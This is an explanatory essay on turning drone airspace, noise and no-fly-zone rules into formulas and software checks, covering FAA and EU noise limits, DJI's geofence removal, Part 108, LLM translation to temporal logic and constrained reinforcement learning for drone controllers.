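The European Union's limits on the aircraft concern *sound power*, the acoustic energy a drone gives off each second. It doesn't depend on where the listener stands. The 81 dB limit for class C1 (drones under 900 g) is also the starting point for class C2, which goes up to 4 kg. There the limit rises with the mass *m* in grams:

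81 + 18.5 log₁₀(*m* ÷ 900).

A 4 kg drone may emit up to 93 dB. Manufacturers of the heavier C3 drones must state the sound power on a label, but no maximum applies.

The United States had no general noise standard for drones when Matternet, a delivery company, applied for certification of its M2 quadcopter in 2018, so the FAA's *Noise Certification Standards* (2022) applied only to that model. They set a limit of 78 dB for the M2 flying level at 250 ft over a microphone. The limit is a *sound exposure level* (SEL), the steady level that would produce the same total sound energy in one second as the whole event. For example, a steady 68 dB lasting ten seconds has an SEL of 78 dB.

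The FAA derived the 78 dB limit from its limit for small helicopters. It extended that limit down to a weight of 527 pounds, then added 3.7 dB using the usual height correction, 12.5 log₁₀(492 ÷ 250), because helicopters are tested at 492 ft rather than 250 ft. A year later, the FAA's *Noise Certification Standards* (2023) set the same 78 dB limit for Amazon's MK27-2, which weighs 91.5 pounds, compared with 29 pounds for the M2 with its package. The helicopter manufacturer Bell had suggested a limit that rises with weight for heavier drones, but the FAA kept a constant one until it had more data.

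Three members of the public called 78 dB unreasonable. One seemed to be thinking of the 65 dB that the FAA uses when planning around airports. The FAA replied that 65 dB is an average over all flights in an area and cannot apply to a single aircraft.

These noise limits are easy to write as a formula, but the formula depends on almost nothing about a particular flight. The manufacturer tests the type once, and the software only has to check that the drone has a valid certificate and is still in the configuration that passed. The noise that reaches people below also depends on how the drone flies. By the same height correction, a drone at 150 ft is 5 dB louder on the ground than one at 375 ft. A slow drone also takes longer to pass, so it can have a higher SEL than a louder but faster one. SEL adds up sound over time, so limiting it with an STL formula requires adding a running total to the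 quantities the program tracks.

### Noise limits on a fleet

The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026), published in July, deals with the noise of whole delivery fleets. It covers package delivery across the United States. Operators who stay within its limits can skip much of the separate review they used to need, which typically took six to eight months. Operators who want to exceed them may still get approval, but need a more detailed noise analysis.

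The assessment uses the *day-night average sound level* (DNL), which averages noise over 24 hours and counts each flight between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. as ten. For *N* daytime overflights with the same SEL,

DNL = SEL + 10 log₁₀(*N*) − 49.4.

The middle term adds up the energy of the *N* flights, and the last term averages it over the 86,400 seconds in a day. With the assessment's rounded figure of 78 dB for the loudest delivery drone and *N* = 1,150, the sum is 78 + 30.6 − 49.4 = 59.2 dB. The FAA gives 59.6 dB because it uses the unrounded level, 78.4 dB.

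The limit of 1,150 flights a day comes from the FAA's threshold for significant noise. The FAA considers an increase of 1.5 dB significant if it leaves a home, school or other noise-sensitive place at 65 dB or more. Because decibels add logarithmically, a new source of 59.7 dB raises a place already at 63.5 dB to 65 dB. A fleet that stays below 59.7 dB therefore cannot cause a significant increase anywhere, even near an airport. If each flight produces 78.4 dB, the formula allows 1,165 flights a day, slightly more than the FAA's limit.

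The assessment's summary describes the 1,150 as "delivery overflights" in one place and as deliveries in others. Appendix C, which contains the calculation, counts deliveries. It assumes that the drone flies out and back along the same path, so 1,150 deliveries mean 2,300 passes over the same house.

The sum is then correct only if 78.4 dB covers both passes. Appendix C supports that reading when it states that its equation takes the sound of "all flight activity occurring for a single delivery". But it also calls 78.4 dB an "overflight" level, and the corrections it describes are for one aircraft passing overhead once. If the figure is for a single pass, *N* should be 2,300 and the result is 62.6 dB, which is above the threshold, and the permitted number of deliveries would fall by half. The FAA needs to clarify which reading is correct before anyone writes this limit into software.

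Noise is greatest around the hub, where the drones take off and land, so the FAA also requires a setback between the hub and noise-sensitive places. The assessment gives the following figures for points directly under the flight path of the loudest drones.

| Deliveries a day | DNL away from the hub (dB) | Distance at which hub noise falls to 59.7 dB (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.0 | 156 |
| 500 | 56.0 | 363 |
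| 1,000 | 59.0 | 490 |
| 1,150 | 59.6 | 593 |

The last figure becomes a minimum setback of 600 ft. The distance grows by more than 100 ft between 1,000 and 1,150 deliveries because by then the noise of passing drones alone almost reaches the threshold. With a few more deliveries, no setback would be enough for a house under the route. A setback is easy to check because it is a distance between two fixed points, which the operator can measure before the first flight.

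### Why one flight cannot break the daily limit

A drone's flight record contains its height, speed and position, and a program can evaluate the earlier formulas from that record alone. It can't check the delivery limit this way because the limit applies to a daily total, and the record of the day's 1,151st flight doesn't include how many flights came before it.

The fleet's software therefore has to keep a running count for each place, *c*, and check it before each take-off. Each night delivery counts as ten daytime ones, so 1,000 daytime deliveries and 15 at night come to 1,000 + 10 × 15 = 1,150, the same as 115 night deliveries alone. If any part of a delivery falls after 10 p.m., the whole delivery counts as a night one.

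The limit of 1,150 weighted deliveries a day is an average over the year, so even a daily count is too simple. The ceiling is 1,150 × 365 = 419,750 weighted deliveries a year, and a hub that works 250 days could make 1,679 on each. The formula always (*c* ≤ 419,750) is simple once the yearly count *c* is defined, but someone has to decide whether the year starts in January or covers the last 365 days.

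Counting flights also only approximates total noise. The 11 drones in the assessment range from 58.5 to 78.4 dB, so the quietest could make almost a hundred times as many deliveries as the loudest for the same DNL. The FAA lets an operator exceed 1,150 by showing that the total noise stays within the limit. A program can handle a mixed fleet by adding up the sound energy of each flight instead of counting flights.

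No single company can track the total noise by itself, though. Suppose two operators each send 700 of the loudest drones a day over the same street. Each causes 57.5 dB, well within the limit, but together they cause 60.5 dB. The FAA intends to look at existing approvals when a new operator applies for the same area, which catches the problem in the planned flights before they begin. To catch it during operation, the companies would have to share a count of their flights.

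A flight controller, learned or otherwise, affects only the noise of a single pass. The dispatcher who releases the flights controls the total noise, so none of this is a task for the controller.

### The Rules of the Air as logic

Limits on height, speed and noise already contain numbers. Most rules for pilots do not, and in 2011 Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tried to turn some of them into logic. They took the UK's Rules of the Air, a text of about 15,000 words, and chose three rules:

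- Two aircraft approaching head-on, "or approximately so", with danger of collision must each turn right.
- Every turn "in the vicinity of an aerodrome" has to be a left turn, unless the pilot has been "told otherwise".
- An aircraft may not taxi without permission.

They left out rules with specific heights and distances because their model of the drone did not include that detail. Their formulas therefore used an older temporal logic that works with true-or-false statements instead of measured quantities. The first rule became "always (if an object is approaching, then the direction is right)".

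A *model checker* then searched every possible run of a simplified drone for one that broke a formula. This model consisted of the drone's decision-making software and stand-ins for the sensors, the navigation system and air traffic control, which could send their messages in any order. All three rules held, and each check took milliseconds. Webster and colleagues next built a more capable version that had 44 plans and chose its actions according to its beliefs and goals. It passed too, but each check took minutes or hours.

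They also deliberately gave collision avoidance no priority over navigation in the software, so the drone could start turning right to avoid another aircraft and then turn left to follow its route. The model checker found the fault. This is the best evidence in the study that the method is useful, since a flight test would reveal the fault only if commands for both turns came at nearly the same moment.

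### Phrases that resist formulas

Much of the law's meaning went into the true-or-false statements, which the model checker took as given. "In the vicinity of an aerodrome" became the statement *nearAerodrome*. An engineer could define it as "within 4 km", but the rule gives no such cutoff, and a drone at 4.1 km could then turn either way. "Approximately" head-on and "danger of collision" were reduced to a single statement that an object is approaching. "Told otherwise" had to cover a controller's instruction, signals on the ground and the pattern of other traffic.

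The first two rules can also conflict when a drone near an aerodrome has to turn left to follow its route and right to avoid a collision. Webster and colleagues resolved this in their first set of formulas by applying the left-turn rule only when no object is approaching. They added this priority themselves, as it was not in the text they quoted.

The formulas for the more capable drone have another gap, because they concern what the software believes. If the software believes an object is approaching, it must believe that the drone is heading right. A drone whose sensors miss the other aircraft can therefore collide with it and still satisfy the formula.

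Pilots also sometimes have to break a rule to stay safe. If an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing and begins to turn left, turning right could cause the collision the rule is meant to prevent. Webster and colleagues taught their drone to turn left in that case, then had to rewrite the formula to match. The new formula requires a right turn if the other aircraft intends to turn right. They checked similar formulas for when it intends to turn left and when its intention is unknown. They call this kind of judgement "airmanship" and argue that all the Rules of the Air depend on it. If so, translating the rules literally into formulas would be wrong even if every word were clearly defined.

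Emergency exceptions cause the same difficulty in Part 107, which lets a remote pilot deviate from any of its rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires. The obvious formula, "always (emergency or the rule holds)", omits the limit on how far the pilot may deviate. A drone with a failing battery may need to cross the corner of a no-fly zone to land, but the formula would also allow it to circle inside the zone. The formula also lets whichever part of the software declares an emergency switch off every other rule.

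Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, consider it impractical to formalise all of the Rules of the Air. They describe a similar difficulty with road traffic law. German law forbids an overtaking driver to endanger anyone following, and the researchers who formalised that rule had to invent a precise meaning for "endanger". Sogokon and colleagues see no current way to formalise aviation requirements that refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could manage.

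### Language models as translators

Few operators are trained to write formulas by hand. In March 2026, Ping and colleagues published a system that uses a language model to translate an English instruction into an STL formula. A planner then searches for a route that satisfies the formula.

They started with a model of half a billion parameters and 20,000 pairs of sentences and formulas from NL2TL, an existing dataset. A larger model wrote out the reasoning from each sentence to its formula, and they trained the smaller model to reproduce it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward valid syntax and similarity to the correct formula. They tested the model on another 4,000 pairs from NL2TL, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the correct formula exactly, apart from differences in notation.

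| Model | Parameters | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 0.5 billion | 45.2% |
| T5, trained | 0.22 billion | 93.1% |
| Small model, trained without reasoning | 0.5 billion | 93.3% |
| Llama 2, trained | 13 billion | 94.8% |
| Small model, trained with reasoning | 0.5 billion | 98.0% |

The result is impressive for so small a model, and a leading model of late 2026 might do as well with no special training. But 98.0 per cent accuracy still means about 80 wrong formulas in 4,000. If each rule in a 100-rule rulebook had the same chance of a correct translation, all 100 would be correct only about 13 per cent of the time. Regulations are probably also harder to translate than the NL2TL test sentences, which each have one correct formula, because regulations contain phrases such as "in the vicinity of" that have none.

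One of the paper's examples shows how easily a plausible formula can omit part of an instruction. The drone is told to avoid two obstacles before reaching a goal and to visit one of two intermediate targets "along the way". The formula requires the drone to eventually visit a target and reach the goal, but in either order, so a drone that flew to the goal first and a target afterwards would satisfy it. Nothing went wrong in the simulation because the planned route happened to follow the intended order.

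The system can also repair a formula that no route satisfies. The planner finds the smallest set of conflicting conditions, and the language model selects whether to relax the timing or the other limits of each one. An optimiser then computes the smallest change. In the single simulated example, a drone limited to 5 m/s could not fly around an obstacle and reach its goal within the required 20 s, so the system extended the deadline to 30 s. Ping and colleagues give no success rate for repairs. They also flew one real mission, in which a DJI drone searched three areas within 60 s while avoiding five no-fly zones.

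The repair step never relaxes a no-fly zone or an obstacle, which is clearly right. But it can relax deadlines, and in airspace law a deadline can be as binding as a boundary. If a drone has permission to be in a zone until 18:00, the repair step can't distinguish "leave by 18:00" from a delivery deadline. Someone has to identify every legal condition and mark it as fixed before the repair begins.

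### Who could certify a formula

A model checker can prove that software satisfies a formula, and other tools can show that two formulas contradict each other, but none of these tools can compare a formula with an English sentence. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to validate their formulas against the required standard of behaviour, but they do not say who. Sogokon and colleagues observe that the examiner fills this role for human drivers, by judging a test drive against a personal interpretation of the rules.

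It makes sense for the regulator to approve the formula itself, because the regulator has authority over what the law means, at least until a court disagrees. A formal-methods specialist can confirm that a formula means what its writer intended, but lacks that authority. A manufacturer is a poor choice because it gains from a lenient reading of the law.

EUROCAE wrote the data format for no-fly zones and EASA accepted it, and the FAA expects to accept industry standards before deliveries begin under its proposed Part 108. A standards body could draft formulas for the common rules in the same way, defining each term and providing a set of example flights. Officials would mark each example as lawful or unlawful without seeing the formula, and the drafters would then check that the sign of the formula's robustness matched the officials' marking in every case. The examples could usefully include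 the flight past the mast, sampled both ways.

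## The view that the operator should answer for compliance

Aviation law mostly makes the operator, the person or company that flies the drone, responsible for ensuring that each flight obeys airspace rules. Supporters of this arrangement want the manufacturer to provide a good map and timely warnings, the operator to decide how to respond, and the authorities to punish operators who break the rules. The FAA, EASA and DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, all take roughly this position. DJI adopted it only after a decade of programming its drones not to enter no-fly zones.

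### DJI's geofence

DJI put no-fly zones into its drones in 2013, when few drone rules existed and no authority required a geofence. In January 2015 one of its Phantom quadcopters crashed on the White House grounds, and that year DJI blocked flights around Washington. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) describes an update that November that added temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires, and let users unlock some zones for lawful work after giving DJI a phone number and a credit card. Senator Chuck Schumer proposed a bill that would have required a geofence in every drone sold in America, but it stalled.

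A DJI drone could not take off inside a restricted zone, and if it flew up to the border, it slowed down and hovered. If it got inside, it landed by itself, and the pilot could steer it only horizontally on the way down, according to Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. In 2019 DJI extended a more precise version of these restrictions to 32 European countries, replacing circles around airports with three-dimensional "bow tie" shapes that followed the runway flight paths.

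Two other manufacturers, Parrot and Yuneec, chose a simpler function that kept the drone within a set distance of its take-off point, as DroneXL's *EASA introduces standard for European drone map to clear confusion* (2022) explains. This function doesn't stop a pilot who takes off beside a prison from flying over it.

DJI began replacing the blocks with warnings in January 2024, in the UK and in EU countries whose official maps met the technical standards, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. In the United States, Restricted Zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", which use FAA data, on 13 January 2025. The app alerts the pilot in these zones, but the drone can now fly there.

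### DJI's reasons

DJI (2025) described the American change as "placing control back in the hands of the drone operators". It argued partly that aviation authorities now publish their own zones. A company's map could omit a legal restriction or close airspace that the law left open, and the company decided who could unlock it. Since January 2026, DJI drones with an EU class label have used only the zones that national authorities publish, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness of safe and legal*. DJI removed its older data so that pilots would not confuse it with the official zones. EASA, which is working with DJI on the transition, said all registered operators should consult the official data, whatever make of drone they fly.

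Official data is a good reason to change the map but a weaker reason to remove the geofence, because DJI could have kept blocking flights at the official boundaries. A better argument for removing it is that drones can fly in many official zones with permission, so if DJI blocked them all, operators would again have to ask the company to unlock them.

DJI also appealed to the principle of "the operator bearing final responsibility", which accurately describes the law. The FAA told Hunterbrook Media that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers", and DJI points out that operators in Europe must make sure they have the latest zone data before they fly. But a drone can still have automatic limits when its operator is responsible for compliance, just as a car can have a speed limiter when its driver is responsible for keeping to the speed limit.

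DJI's remaining reason was Remote ID, a radio broadcast of the drone's identity and position that works like a number plate. The American requirement took effect in early 2024, and DJI said it gives authorities "the tools they need to enforce existing rules". Remote ID can help the police find the pilot of a drone that enters the zone, but it can't prevent the drone from entering.

### A European standard for warnings

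CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, published EN 4709-003 in March 2026. Manufacturers can use it to show that a drone meets the EU's requirement for geo-awareness. According to the text in iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*, the drone must warn the remote pilot that it may breach a zone from the side, above or below. The warning can be a sound, a light, a message or a vibration in the controller. Where several restrictions apply in one place, the software must use the strictest.

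The standard does not require the drone to turn back. A manufacturer may add a geofence, but the drone must still give the warnings, and the geofence must work smoothly with the flight control system. The standard sets separate tests for the geofence's manoeuvre and for the information the pilot receives about it.

To test the warnings, the manufacturer flies the drone at its maximum speed towards a boundary, both head-on and at an angle of less than 5 degrees. If the drone has an automatic mode, the manufacturer also gives it a route that crosses a zone. The drone has to pass each test three times, in the air or on a representative test bench such as a simulator. When a test includes the pilot's response, at least 3 seconds must pass between the alert and the pilot's first action, unless the manufacturer can justify another figure.

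Because of those 3 s, the drone in the earlier braking example, flying at 15 m/s, needs more than twice as much room to stop if a pilot has to respond.

| Who responds | Time before braking starts | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic geofence | 0.5 s | 35.6 m |
| Pilot who takes 3 s | 3.5 s | 80.6 m |
| Pilot who takes 10 s | 10.5 s | 185.6 m |

A manufacturer that designs for a pilot who reacts in 3 s needs to give the alert at least 80.6 m from the zone. If the pilot takes 10 s to react to an alert at that distance, the drone stops 105 m inside the zone.

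A longer warning distance would help pilots who react slowly but annoy everyone else. At an angle of 5 degrees to the boundary, the same drone approaches it at only 1.3 m/s, so an alert at 80.6 m comes about a minute before it would cross. A pilot inspecting a fence next to a zone would hear the alarm throughout the flight and might learn to ignore it. The software could instead alert the pilot at a fixed time before the predicted crossing. A warning time of 5.4 s gives the same 80.6 m in a head-on approach, but in the shallow approach the alert would come about 7 m from the boundary, and a gust could carry the drone across. The standard leaves this choice to the manufacturer but requires some extra margin.

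The CEN standard also leaves much of the safety work to the pilot. It sets no reliability or availability requirement for the warning function, although the drone must alert the pilot if the function fails or degrades. Handling permissions is optional, and the standard assumes that zone data does not need updating during the flight. These choices are reasonable when a pilot has studied the map and is watching the drone, but they would be a poor basis for flights that nobody is watching.

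### A collision and an arrest

Critics of DJI's change argue that it lets anyone buy a drone and fly it over an airport or military base with only an alert to deter them. Hunterbrook Media, which has an affiliated investment firm but declared no related positions when it published, warned that hundreds of sensitive sites might now have to buy counter-drone equipment. The criticism is most convincing for careless pilots, because a geofence could stop someone who never reads the alerts, while a determined intruder can choose a drone that lacks one.

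Hunterbrook's main example is a collision on 9 January 2025, when a DJI Mini struck and seriously damaged a Canadian firefighting aircraft in FAA-restricted airspace over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The collision happened four days before DJI's American change took effect, so the change can't have caused it. DJI's geofence could enforce a new restriction only if the drone had downloaded it over the internet before the flight, and Hunterbrook does not establish whether this one had. The case is better evidence of gaps in the old geofence. It also shows why enforcement after the fact isn't enough on its own, since fining the pilot would not return the damaged aircraft to service.

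During the 2026 World Cup, American police enforced the rules without DJI's geofence. On 11 June, the opening day, a 26-year-old man allegedly flew a DJI Mavic 3 in restricted airspace near a World Cup event in Houston. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reports that he was trying to film a church and now faces charges. The old geofence might well have stopped him if his drone had downloaded the restriction and he had not been able to unlock it.

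The case shows that the authorities can find and charge a pilot. But this case and the other arrests and seizures don't show that DJI's change made breaches more common. Police look harder for drones at a World Cup than on an ordinary weekend, and nobody counts the pilots who saw a warning and turned back.

DJI removed the geofence at different times in different countries, which would allow a fairer comparison. Drones in Belgium, Germany and France lost it about five months before those in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg, and a year before those in the rest of the EU. If the geofence was preventing many breaches, breaches per DJI flight should have risen in the first group in early 2024 and stayed flat elsewhere. An analyst would need detection equipment that worked equally well before and after the change, and an estimate of the number of flights.

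### Finding the pilot afterwards

Punishment deters only people who expect the police to identify them. In the EU, Remote ID is mandatory only for drones above 250 g, and some DJI Mini models weigh less than that. In June 2026, EASA and the industry discussed a draft that would lower the threshold to 100 g. The draft would also prevent drones with Remote ID from taking off until someone had entered a valid operator registration number. The first changes could take effect in mid-2028, according to DroneXL (2026).

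The draft would therefore let software block an anonymous flight, while a registered operator could still fly into a no-fly zone after a warning. That makes sense if the aim is to hold operators responsible. DroneXL objects that hostile operators will never register. That is true, but they would not use a drone with a working geofence either. Both measures can influence only careless pilots, and a geofence stops them from entering the zone, whereas registration only helps to punish them afterward.

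The EU may return to geofences. In its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026), the European Commission promises to assess the technical conditions for future geofencing functions, which could stop "compliant drones from unintentionally entering sensitive or high-risk areas". The plan followed a series of airport closures in late 2025 after reported drone sightings, though DroneXL says many of those sightings were planes or stars.

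### Part 108 and flights without a pilot

A warning is much less useful when the drone has no pilot. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would cover drones flown beyond any human operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS) for deliveries, farming, surveying and other work. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and received more than a million comments (FAA, 2025).

Part 108 would move responsibility for the flight from the remote pilot to the operator, usually a company. Pilot Institute, an American training company, explains that the operator would have to appoint an operations supervisor with final authority over safety and security. Flight coordinators would oversee the drones, sometimes several at once. They would need at least five hours' experience with that model of drone but no pilot certificate. Because the drone largely flies itself, they would have only limited controls, through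 a simplified interface.

The FAA would approve the area in which a company may fly, with stricter conditions where more people live or gather. A company flying within half a mile of a group of 100 or more people, for example, would need a full operating certificate, which involves closer FAA oversight than a permit. A company with only a permit could have no more than 100 delivery drones.

Before each flight, the company would also declare its own keep-in zone, called an *operational intent*, which consists of one or more connected volumes of airspace with start and end times. Companies could then compare plans and remove any overlaps before take-off.

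*Conformance monitoring* checks in real time whether the drone is staying within its declared volume. An outside data service could do this under a companion rule, Part 146, or the operator could run the service itself. The check can catch errors that a map of no-fly zones would miss. For example, a drone that drifts 40 m off course over empty farmland may avoid every restricted zone but could still enter a volume that another company has declared. The other company's drone can move out of the way if it has the conformance data.

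The proposal also covers how closely an operator keeps to its plans on average over a period. Suppose a company makes 1,000 flights of 20 minutes each and its drones stay inside their volumes 99 per cent of the time. They still spend 200 minutes outside, which is 1,200 departures if each lasts 10 seconds. The average would help the FAA spot a careless company, but it gives equal weight to time spent drifting over a field and time spent in a prison's airspace.

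None of this is in force yet. On 3 December 2026 the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs was still reviewing the final rule, which it had received on 10 July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Congress had set a deadline of 7 December. The final rule may differ from the proposal because the FAA had reopened comments in January on when drones should have right of way over crewed aircraft and how those aircraft should signal their position.

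### Who acts on the warning

Flight coordinators can't replace pilots if every warning needs a quick response. Suppose one coordinator oversees 20 drones, each drone raises an alert once an hour on average, and each alert takes a minute to resolve. The coordinator is then busy a third of the time, so about one alert in three has to wait. A drone flying at 15 m/s travels 900 m for every minute its alert waits.

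Supporters of operator responsibility can reply that the operator is a company whose software can act on the warning. That is a good answer if the company leaves enough distance for the software to respond and the drone to stop. Suppose there is a 50 m gap between the company's declared volume and a no-fly zone, and a drone leaves the volume heading straight for the zone. The drone needs 35.6 m to stop, so the monitoring service has just under a second to detect the departure and send a command. If that takes 2 s, the drone stops 15.6 m inside the zone. A gap of 66 m would have been enough. If the radio link can also drop out for 5 s, the gap has to grow by another 75 m. A company that doesn't want to give up that much airspace has to put the response on board the drone.

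A company that builds a geofence still answers for any breach, which gives it a reason to build a good one, but legal responsibility doesn't itself prevent a breach. Operator responsibility is therefore compatible with every technical method of compliance, and it works best where the operator controls the cause of the breach. A delivery company chooses its routes, obtains its permissions and decides how many flights to release, so it makes sense to hold it responsible for all three.

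A learned flight controller is harder for the company to answer for. If it brakes at only 3 m/s², as in the earlier example, the drone needs 45 m to stop, and the 66 m gap is about 9 m too short. The monitoring service tracks the drone's position, so it may detect nothing wrong until the drone has left its volume. The service then sends a command to brake, but the same controller executes it and brakes just as weakly.

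The company could allow for this by keeping a wider gap if it knew the weakest braking to expect. A company that buys its drones would have to get that figure from the manufacturer. Part 108 would require the manufacturer to declare that the design meets accepted standards. If the company then loads a new control policy, as RAPTOR's users can from a memory card, it needs a new figure.

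## The view that the controller should be trained to comply

Many machine-learning researchers want to build the airspace rules into the controller's training, so that the finished policy keeps clear of no-fly zones without anyone correcting it. They favor this approach because the engineers who train a learned controller can make it brake harder, which an operator who buys the drone can't do.

### Penalties and shortcuts

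The simplest method is to subtract points whenever the drone enters a no-fly zone. Suppose a delivery earns 100 points if the drone flies straight through the zone and 60 if it goes around, because the detour takes longer. If the penalty for entering is 30, the illegal route still scores 70. Training searches for the highest total, so it produces a policy that breaks the rule on every flight.

A penalty of 50 would fix this route, but not one where the shortcut saves 60. The engineer can't choose an enormous penalty, because wind sometimes pushes a drone over a boundary. If the careful route carries a 10 per cent risk of drifting into the zone, a penalty of 1,000 subtracts 100 points on average. That is more than the delivery earns, so the best policy is never to take off.

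Researchers still use fixed penalties. In *UAV Trajectory Optimization via Improved Noisy Deep Q-Network* (2026), a simulated drone receives a set reward when it satisfies a constraint and loses the same amount when it doesn't. In *Safe and Economical UAV Trajectory Planning in Low-Altitude Airspace* (Gong and Chang, 2025), the planner receives 8 points for a step that collects data and loses at most 0.4 for a step inside a no-fly zone. Unless the simulator ends the flight at the boundary, the reward for one step of data collection offsets the maximum penalty for 20 steps inside the zone.

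### Limits on expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the rule separate from the reward. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its own limit *d*. Constrained reinforcement learning then searches for the policy that achieves the

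highest E[total reward], provided that E[cost *i*] ≤ *d*ᵢ for every cost *i*.

E stands for the expected value, the average over all the flights that the policy could produce. A cost might be 1 for a flight that enters a zone and 0 for any other. A limit of 0.01 would then allow breaches on 1 per cent of flights. Another cost could count the seconds a drone spends above 120 m. The engineer decides how many breaches to tolerate and no longer has to decide how many minutes of delivery time a breach is worth.

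The *Lagrangian method* turns each limit back into a penalty but adjusts the size of the penalty during training. That size is the *multiplier*, λ. The training program first improves the policy so as to increase

reward − λ × (cost − *d*).

It then measures the average cost *C* and updates the multiplier:

λ ← λ + η × (*C* − *d*).

The step size η controls how fast λ changes, and the program replaces any negative λ with zero. The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

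Suppose the delivery drone can choose among three routes. The route through the zone earns 100 points and breaches the rule every time. A route along the edge earns 65, but wind pushes the drone into the zone on 5 per cent of flights. A wide detour earns 60 and never causes a breach. The limit is 0.01 breaches per flight, η is 70 and λ starts at 30. To keep the arithmetic short, assume training finds the best route in every round.

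| Round | λ | Best route | Breaches per flight | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | Through the zone | 1.00 | 70 × 0.99 = +69.3 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 99.3 | Along the edge | 0.05 | 70 × 0.04 = +2.8 | 102.1 |
| 3 | 102.1 | Wide detour | 0 | 70 × (−0.01) = −0.7 | 101.4 |

In round 2 the edge route scores 65 − 0.05 × 99.3 = 60.04, slightly more than the detour's 60. By round 3 the penalty λ has passed 100, so the detour scores higher. λ then falls by 0.7 a round until it drops below 100, when the edge route scores higher again and λ rises by 2.8. In the long run, one round in five uses the edge route, so breaches average 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01 per flight, exactly the limit.

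The method therefore uses the whole allowance whenever breaches bring extra reward. The result also depends on when the engineer stops training, since a policy from an edge round breaches five times as often as the limit allows. A real network's swings are less abrupt because it changes gradually, but Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* that Lagrangian methods can overshoot the limit and oscillate.

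Constrained Policy Optimization (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) restricts each change to the policy instead of adjusting a penalty. It is still a standard reference, but two drone studies from the second half of 2026 use multipliers. One of them, *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. The simulated drone flew through a 40 by 40 m forest using a laser scanner with a range of 4 m. Collisions and flying too close to an obstacle both added to its cost.

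With 300 obstacles in the forest, the constraint raised the share of flights that reached the goal without a collision from 66 to 87 per cent. Starting the training in sparser forests raised it further, to 95 per cent. All the published rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 test flights, so the best policy probably failed on seven of them. The constraint also covered severe boundary violations, but Zhang and colleagues handled the ordinary height range with a penalty in the reward, so the rule most like an aviation height limit had no constraint of its own in training.

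### Fixed and adaptive penalties compared

Tan and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty. Their quadrotor flew at about 1 m/s through a simulated room with four cylindrical obstacles. It could pass through the cylinders, so they were more like no-fly zones than walls. Each policy flew the same 10,240 test cases.

| Training method | Flights that entered an obstacle | Flights that reached the goal |
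|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight fixed at 4 | 99.23% | 100% |
| Penalty weight fixed at 16 | 8.66% | 67.9% |
| Penalty weight fixed at 32 | 0.29% | 19.4% |
| Weight adjusted during training | 0.44% | 100% |
| B2N, an earlier method with its own fixed penalty | 0.00% | 100% |

With the penalty weight fixed at 4, almost every flight cut through an obstacle, and raising it to 32 prevented nearly all of these violations but left four flights in five short of the goal. The adaptive penalty avoided both failures. Its multiplier started at 8 and settled at 2.29, and since this is even lower than the fixed weight of 4, the final value can't explain the result. The high penalty early in training may have led the policy to learn safer routes, but the comparison includes no run with the weight fixed at 8.

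B2N's result weakens the case for constraints. It uses a different form of penalty, and with it the drone reached every goal without entering an obstacle. The adaptive policy's cost on the flying task was 31 per cent lower because it flew closer to the obstacles, but it entered one on about 45 flights. For an airspace rule, the lower cost does not justify those entries. However, when Tan and colleagues doubled the number of obstacles and narrowed the gaps, the adaptive policy reached the goal on 99.0 per cent of flights, compared with 58.3 per cent for B2N.

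*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) set a harder test, in which a quadrotor had to follow a loop that rose above a 3 m ceiling. Policies trained with penalties or constraints either strayed far from the loop or flew above the ceiling. The paper proposes a rival method, so a specialist in constrained training might have trained those policies to perform better. But the conflict between task and rule is realistic, because a delivery address can lie just beyond a no-fly zone.

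### Learning the permitted commands first

*Action mapping* splits the training into two stages so that engineers don't have to set penalties for breaking rules. They first write a *feasibility model*, a program that checks whether a command is permitted in a given situation, and use it to train a network that generates all the permitted commands. They then use ordinary reinforcement learning to train another network to choose among those commands.

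Suppose only headings between 30 and 90 degrees keep an aircraft clear of a zone. The feasibility network maps the numbers from 0 to 1 onto these headings, so 0 becomes 30 degrees, 0.25 becomes 45 and 1 becomes 90. The other network outputs only a number from 0 to 1, which determines the heading the aircraft flies. Since every output gives a legal heading, the second stage of training spends no time on illegal ones.

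In *Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Theile, Zapata Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a simulated aircraft that had to photograph target areas while avoiding no-fly zones. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop at a boundary, so it needs room to turn away. At 20 m/s and the maximum bank of 45 degrees, its tightest turn has a radius of about 41 m, so it needs at least that much room to avoid a zone directly ahead. Every 5 s the policy chose a new curve to fly. The feasibility model checked points along the curve and rejected it if any point lay in a no-fly zone or off the map, or if the curve was too sharp or of unsuitable length.

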